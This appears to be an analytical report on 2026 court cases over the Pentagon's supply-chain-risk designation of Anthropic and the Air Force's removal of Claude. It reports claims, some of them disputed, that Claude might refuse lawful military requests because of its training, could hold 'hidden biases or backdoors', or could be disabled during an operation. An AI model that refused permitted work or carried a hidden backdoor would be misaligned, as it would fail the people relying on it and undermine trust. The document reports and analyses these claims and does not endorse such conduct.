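In a retaliation case, the company must first show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving it would have acted the same way without the speech. Amodei had published an essay on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. He announced his refusal of the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, and Trump and Hegseth acted the next day. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and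 Michael complained in his risk memo about the company's hostility in the press. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of the company.

The government's best reply was that this was a dispute over contract terms. Michael's memo began with Anthropic's contract terms, and the press was only one of its four reasons. A buyer can reasonably distrust a supplier because of how it negotiates, and the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, as Lin accepted. But it could have refused to buy Claude without Hegseth forbidding every military contractor to do business with Anthropic.

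Lin also rejected the government's argument for a more lenient test, known as Pickering after a Supreme Court case. When public employees or contractors say the government punished them for speaking, courts use this test to weigh their interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that the test did not apply and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. According to Lee and colleagues, she found that Amodei's statements about military and surveillance AI remained protected even though they also served as a negotiating position.

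The second ground was due process, the Fifth Amendment right to fair treatment before the government takes away liberty or property. The government normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before barring it from federal contracts. Hegseth's letter took effect immediately and gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal. The government showed Anthropic the documents behind the decision only after the company sued. Lin found no urgency that justified skipping the usual steps. Hegseth's timetable supports her finding, since he had allowed the software to remain in use for up to six months.

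### The thin record

The third ground was that Hegseth had misused Section 3252 and had no reasonable basis for the designation. The written evidence was almost entirely Michael's four-page memo of 2 March, which came after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans on 27 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before the memo.

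Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also warned of "drift", in which Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. But he did not explain how Anthropic could do any of this to software it could not reach after the military installed it. An installed model also does not drift, because Anthropic can update Claude only by training a new model to replace it.

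Michael's accounts of Anthropic's behavior were also weak. He cited an executive's question about a military operation, but the record did not show whether the executive was worried about the operation's morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. In court the government also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI's Pentagon deal. The press published the memo on 4 March, the day after Hegseth's designation, and nothing suggested that the government had seen it earlier.

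The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was about trust, since two equally opaque models can come from companies with very different intentions. An official who believes that one supplier wants to harm the military has good reason to exclude it and keep using the other, but needs some evidence of that intention. Lin found none, and wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

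She also relied on the government's conduct, including the contract language that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation. Sending that language can be defended, since better terms would have removed one of the risks in Michael's memo. But they would have done little about the worst risk, because a contract would hardly stop a company willing to sabotage the military.

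The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law required. The record contained no risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, and the recommendation to Hegseth came from the under secretary for acquisition and the department's chief information officer. They cited a risk analysis from the chief information officer and attached Michael's memo. Neither the memo nor Hegseth's letters to Congress explained what milder measures the department had considered. The government admitted procedural errors, and Lin held that they were serious enough to matter.

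The chief information officer who joined that recommendation also wrote the memos ordering Claude's removal, so the August reversal is less likely to have begun with a change of view in her office. A court could still have forced her to act.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the measures violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for agencies that had done nothing or taken only temporary steps.

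### What Lin ordered

In a separate order, Lin cancelled the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. According to Lee and colleagues, she also cancelled nine agencies' instructions for carrying out Trump's ban. She permanently barred the remaining defendants from enforcing the measures and told them to rescind their own guidance and instructions. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* described the order as barring rules meant to cut the company off from the federal government.

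The government asked for a short delay, but Lin refused. She reasoned that the government had obeyed her March injunction for more than five months and could not point to any harm. Her order therefore took effect at once, although the government had 60 days to appeal.

Paragraph 14 of the order left the Pentagon free to decline to buy Claude or switch to another supplier, as long as it used lawful means. The Pentagon could also keep enforcing the Section 4713 designation, because Lin had no power over it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the government won the Washington case in September.

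Air Force contractors still could not use Claude for work under contracts that contained the Section 4713 clause. For other contracts, the government had lost one possible basis for demanding removal and would have needed another, such as a change to the contract. The parts of AFRL's notice that Breaking Defense quoted did not distinguish between the two types of contract.

### If the message came after the ruling

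Lin ruled on Thursday 27 August, exactly six months after Hegseth's original post. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported the decision at 10:42 p.m. Washington time. Two working days remained in August, Friday the 28th and Monday the 31st, and AFRL's contractors had to finish removing Claude by Tuesday 1 September.

If the Air Force sent its message on one of those two days, the simplest explanation is that it was complying with the ruling. Lin had told the defendants to rescind instructions based on the measures she had cancelled, and the Department of War was the lead defendant. A lawyer reviewing AFRL's notice that Friday would have seen that its demand was arguably too broad and its deadline was four days away. Telling contractors to wait would have reduced the risk of disobeying a court order while officials worked out which contracts they could still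 enforce.

This would also explain why the department kept its 29 September deadline. The Air Force could have paused a demand aimed at every contractor while the Pentagon kept relying on Section 4713. Michael said on 3 September that the designation still applied to the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). His statement fits a limited pause by the Air Force, but not a Pentagon decision to drop the ban.

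However, the government's earlier behavior counts against this explanation. Davies continued with the removal after Lin's March injunction, and the Air Force and AFRL sent their own instructions while the injunction was in force. Officials evidently thought they could obey Lin and still make contractors remove Claude. Her August order repeated much of what she had already required, so they could have reached the same conclusion again.

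Since March, Lin had replaced a temporary suspension with a final cancellation and had told the defendants to withdraw instructions as well as stop enforcing the measures. Either change could have made Air Force lawyers more careful. But nobody has produced a message that cites her ruling, so any link between it and the reversal is an inference, even if the dates turn out to fit.

A message sent that late would also have done little for contractors who had followed AFRL's schedule, because companies planning to meet a Tuesday deadline had probably removed much of the software by the previous Friday. It would mainly have helped companies that were running late or whose removal work depended on a final contract change.

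### If the message came before the ruling

Lin had not issued her final judgment for most of August, so if the Air Force rescinded the order during that time, it could not have been complying with that judgment. It might still have paused the removal in case the government lost.

Such caution would have made financial sense, because a contractor that replaced Claude before a judge cancelled the ban might ask the government to pay for the switch. AFRL could avoid some of those costs by waiting a few weeks, and it had time to do so before the Pentagon's deadline.

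But the government already risked losing in court when AFRL sent its notice. Lin had found that Anthropic would probably win, and the Washington judges had heard arguments seven weeks earlier. On 15 July, Mayer Brown told contractors to expect decisions in both cases in the coming months. An official worried about the courts had good reason not to send the notice. Caution could explain the reversal only if something made the risk seem more serious between 9 July and the August message.

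The final briefs of 3 August are a possible but weak explanation for the reversal. They left the Washington case ready for a decision, but nothing in them showed how the judges would rule. The panel had sided with the government in April, and the Pentagon could reasonably expect to keep the Section 4713 designation even if it lost in California. Anthropic's letter of 19 August is an even weaker explanation, because lawyers routinely tell appeals courts about new legal authorities.

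This explanation rests only on the fact that waiting would have been sensible. No known message mentions the pending cases, and no similar messages from the Army or the Navy at about the same time are known. Either would be good evidence, the second because Army and Navy contractors faced the same legal uncertainty.

### If AFRL was correcting its own schedule

The administrative explanation does not depend on the courts. AFRL had set its removal date four weeks before the Pentagon's. Senior Air Force officials may have noticed the difference and directed the laboratory to follow the department's schedule. Contractors would then have been told to "hold off" even though the ban had not changed.

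AFRL may also have run out of time to act on the contractors' reports. Each contractor that reported using Claude might have needed a contracting officer to approve a new tool, a later delivery date or a higher price. If many reported at once, the officers could easily have fallen behind. A contractor that removed Claude before its officer had acted might have been unable to deliver what its contract required, so telling companies to wait would have been reasonable.

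A schedule correction would explain why one laboratory paused while the rest of the department continued. It would not require a change of policy toward Anthropic, and it is consistent with any date in August. It would also explain why the message attracted little attention, since a schedule correction would interest few people outside the companies that received it.

The main objection is that AFRL had set its deadline before the Pentagon's to leave a margin. Moving it to 29 September would have removed that margin, which a laboratory already struggling with paperwork would have needed more than ever. There is also no sign that the Pentagon wanted every office to use the same date. Mayer Brown found that offices across the department were setting different deadlines, which suggests that officials tolerated the variation.

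Knowing who sent the message would help to distinguish the two versions of this explanation. A correction from above is more likely if it came from Air Force headquarters, and a backlog is more likely if it came from AFRL or its contracting officers. If either version is right, the message probably gave contractors a later date or told them to wait for instructions about their own contracts. No source describes either, so this explanation is also an inference.

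The legal and administrative explanations could both be right. AFRL's early deadline gave the Air Force four weeks to stop and consult its lawyers without missing the Pentagon's date. An office with a 29 September deadline would have had less reason to send an urgent message after Lin's ruling, because its contractors would still have had a month to finish.

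## What the Pentagon and the courts did next, September to December 2026

The Pentagon kept removing Claude through September and defending its right to do so. Its leaders did not share any new attitude to Anthropic that the Air Force's August message may have reflected.

### Lutnick and Michael disagree in public

On Wednesday 2 September, a day after AFRL's original deadline for removing Claude, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Bloomberg Television that Anthropic had "gotten religion" and resolved its differences with the administration. He appeared the same day at a Group of 20 technology meeting in North Carolina with Tom Brown, an Anthropic executive who had worked with him to end the export controls on Fable and Mythos. A contractor who heard only Lutnick could have concluded that the ban was over.

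Michael contradicted him the next day, writing on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the department and "for the Defense Industrial Base", Bloomberg reported. The industrial base means the companies that supply the military, including the Air Force's research contractors. Judge Lin had cancelled one of the two designations the previous week. Michael did not mention her ruling, but his statement was accurate because the designation under Section 4713 still stood.

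Lutnick had settled an argument about who could have access to Anthropic's models, but the settlement did not bind the Pentagon. Michael's reply is better evidence about the August rescission, because it suggests that the Pentagon's leaders had not just decided to go easier on contractors. If they had, he would have had no reason to remind the whole industry that the designation applied to it, and an under secretary seldom corrects a cabinet member in public. His post does not rule out a short postponement, or a decision that Air Force officials made without consulting him.

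### The move off Claude

On 10 September, Michael told reporters at a defense industry conference that "about 90%" of the military's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers. Vincent reported that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. In June, Michael had put the figure at about two-thirds, so the work had continued over the summer, with no sign of a department-wide pause in August.

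Michael did not say whether the 90% measured systems, users or the amount of computing. The remaining 10% may have included the systems that were hardest to change. He said that Maven had moved months earlier and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok, which suited different missions.

For unclassified work, the Pentagon had recently added new models to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Officials who used it gave Vincent mixed reviews. One had told his team to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it to him. Another paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems.

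That second official blamed the platform more than the models on it. GenAI.mil did not let users build agents, connect a model to their email or call it from other software. A research contractor could buy all these features from one of Anthropic's rivals, so the official's complaint is weak evidence that contractors needed Claude in particular. The complaint does show that some people inside the department still preferred Claude while their leaders were removing it.

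On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, states that the department had planned to finish by the end of August but ran about two months late because Claude was part of several systems. The delay looks shorter than that, since 5 October is only five weeks after the end of August. In April, Davies had moved the department's deadline to 29 September, so the Pentagon came close to meeting its own deadline but missed Trump's by more than a month.

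The BBC's sources reportedly said that Claude was still in Maven only days earlier, which contradicts Michael's account. Both versions could be partly true if Palantir had moved most users to other models and left Claude running in some older workflows, but no source confirms that. If the BBC's sources were right, removing Claude from Maven took about seven months from Davies' first memo. That is longer than the most optimistic forecasts in the spring, but much shorter than the 12 to 18 months that one contractor had predicted for certifying a whole new system.

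The slow removal supports the claim that Claude was hard to replace, at least in large systems that many people used every day. On 1 September, when AFRL's contractors were supposed to have finished removing it, the Pentagon was still running some of its own classified work on Claude. Air Force officials may therefore have found it awkward to hold a small research company to an earlier date than the Pentagon could meet. This is an inference, and it would explain extending the deadline better than cancelling the order.

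It is also unclear whether the National Security Agency was included when use ended in October. The agency is part of the department, but Michael had put the kind of work it does with Mythos, finding and fixing software flaws, in a separate category.

### The appeals court's ruling of 25 September

Michael had told the conference that the case in Washington was "the more important one" and that he expected a decision within a month or two. Fifteen days later, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under Section 4713, part of a 2018 procurement law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

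The conditions for using Section 4713 are much like those for Section 3252. Section 4713 defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone may sabotage a product, add malicious functions or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt how it works. Anthropic had not sabotaged anything, so the case depended on whether the limits it placed on Claude could meet that definition.

The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to the opinion, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists among its case documents. It relied on three facts:

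- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing things the company wants to prevent.
- These restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once.
- A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

The first fact helps the government most. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution. This training stays in the model after the military installs it. The government had failed to show that Anthropic could remotely switch off an installed model, but the majority did not need that claim. A commander could lose the use of Claude in the middle of an operation because of how Anthropic had trained it months before. Katsas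 called this a "deeply sobering prospect", Reuters reported.

The other two facts are weaker. The best-known refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, not the military one. Lin had found that Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. That assurance gave the department less reason to be unsure, though a misunderstanding can still make a buyer nervous.

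The majority's reasoning could also apply to Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI and Google train their models to refuse some requests too, and the government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar models. Unlike Anthropic, the other companies had accepted the Pentagon's contract terms. Accepting "all lawful uses" gives the military grounds to demand a fix when a model refuses a lawful order, but it does not remove the refusals already trained into the model.

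### Notice and free speech

Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had violated its right to due process. Section 4713 normally requires an agency to notify a supplier and hear its response before excluding it. In an urgent case, the agency may exclude the supplier first, then notify it and hear its response "as soon as practicable". The majority held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly, explained its reasons and given the company a fair chance to contest them.

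The dates make that holding debatable. Hegseth's determination was dated 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that it did not receive the document until 19 March. According to the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the judges on 4 June that it had received the government's decision on whether to reconsider. The exclusion applied for those three months. The law allows some delay of this kind only if the threat was urgent, which is hard to argue given Hegseth's six-month phase-out.

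On free speech, the majority decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) treated this as the main point of the case. The distinction is sound in principle, because a buyer may refuse to deal with a supplier that rejects its terms even if the supplier has also criticized it publicly. It is harder to apply here because the terms Anthropic refused were about the same two subjects as its public statements.

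### How the ruling fits with Lin's judgment

The two decisions left the government's measures in different positions, and none of the court orders conflicted.

| Measure | Court that reviewed it | Position after 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under Section 3252 | Lin's court in San Francisco | Cancelled |
| Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic | Lin's court in San Francisco | Cancelled |
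| Trump's order to civilian agencies | Lin's court in San Francisco | Blocked |
| Designation under Section 4713 | D.C. Circuit in Washington | Upheld |

The judges disagreed about the evidence. Lin opened her judgment in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California by describing the government's justification with the words "The record is slim". The majority in Washington considered much the same material and found it ample.

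Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 is about what an "adversary" might do, so Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic was hostile and found none. Section 4713 refers to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to a supplier with no wish to harm the military.

The judges were also reviewing different actions. Lin considered Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, which looks much more like punishment than a decision to stop buying its product. The appeals court reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Katsas also gave the secretary more room for judgment, writing that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that Hegseth had stayed within the law and the Constitution.

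These differences do not fully reconcile the rulings. Both courts examined decisions that Hegseth made in the same week for much the same stated reasons, but Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, and the majority held that it had not. A higher court may have to resolve the conflict.

### What contractors had to do

The appeals court ruled on a Friday, and the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude was the following Tuesday, 29 September. If the Air Force had merely given AFRL's contractors the department's later deadline, they now had four days left. A company that had stopped removing Claude in August because it expected the courts to end the ban risked missing the deadline.

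After the ruling, contractors still had to keep Claude out of defense contracts with the Section 4713 clause but could still use it in their other business. But in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

That goes further than the law required, but it could make commercial sense. Suppose a company sells navigation software to both airlines and the Air Force. Its programmers are allowed to use Claude on the airline version. But if the two versions share code, the company has to keep anything Claude works on out of the military version and be able to prove it. A small company might find it cheaper to give all its programmers a different tool, while a large one with separate defense and civilian divisions could more easily keep Claude in the civilian one.

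Contractors also lacked a clear central instruction. Before the ruling, the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the government had not issued a formal exclusion order against Anthropic under the 2018 law. Companies had been working from the designation, the Pentagon's memos and requests from their own contracting officers. The appeals court's decision made the designation more secure but did not make those requests more consistent.

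The Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of four trade groups that had supported Anthropic in the case, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased the kinds of conduct that could make a company a supply-chain risk and added to contractors' uncertainty. For example, a drone maker whose software blocks flights near airports has also built in a limit that could frustrate a military user. The Pentagon would probably need more than that to exclude the company, since the majority also relied on past refusals and on a dispute about a real operation. But suppliers could not tell from the decision how much more it would need.

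The 25 September ruling could help show why the Air Force reversed its order in August. If the Air Force had paused removal to wait for the courts, it no longer had that reason after the ruling and should have told contractors to resume soon afterwards. If AFRL had only been correcting its schedule, it had no need to send anything new, because the 29 September deadline already applied.

### The request for a rehearing

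On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to have the case reheard, either by the same three judges or by the full court, which is known as rehearing en banc. Appeals courts seldom agree to rehear a case en banc, and Anthropic had to show that the case was exceptionally important or that the decision conflicted with earlier ones. It argued both, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

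Anthropic mainly objected that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress required. In a filing described by Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that under the decision, American companies risked punishment whenever they refused a Pentagon demand.

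Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its interpretation and thought Congress's own words showed it had been worried about a different kind of threat. This is the most promising objection to the ruling, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it, and a safety limit that Anthropic openly disclosed has little in common with sabotage. The government can reply that "any person" and "otherwise" are broad words, and that a hidden refusal is just as dangerous to troops whatever the supplier intended.

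A week after Anthropic's petition, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting it. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, both former national security advisers. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) described the group as bipartisan, although these three all served Democratic presidents.

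The former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Congress had given this court sole power to review such designations, so no other appeals court could disagree, though the Supreme Court still could. The officials called the Pentagon's security rationale a pretext, noting that the department had announced the penalty on social media before formally justifying it. They said a proper process would have examined the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. In their view, the department had not explained why it should conduct such surveillance or how it could do so lawfully, and had not reconciled such weapons with US commitments under international law.

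Their point about the order of events is strong, and Lin had relied on the same sequence. Their argument about the two uses is less likely to persuade the court. The Pentagon said throughout that it wanted freedom to use Claude for anything lawful, and denied that it was asking for a tool to spy on Americans. The judges had also heard from such people before. In the original case, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from former senior national security officials, and one supported the government.

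As of 20 November, the D.C. Circuit had still not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree, because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the full court is willing to overrule such panels, but three examples are little evidence of how often it does so. Agreeing to rehear the case would not by itself suspend the designation, so defense contractors would still have to keep Claude out of the work the designation covers during the rehearing.
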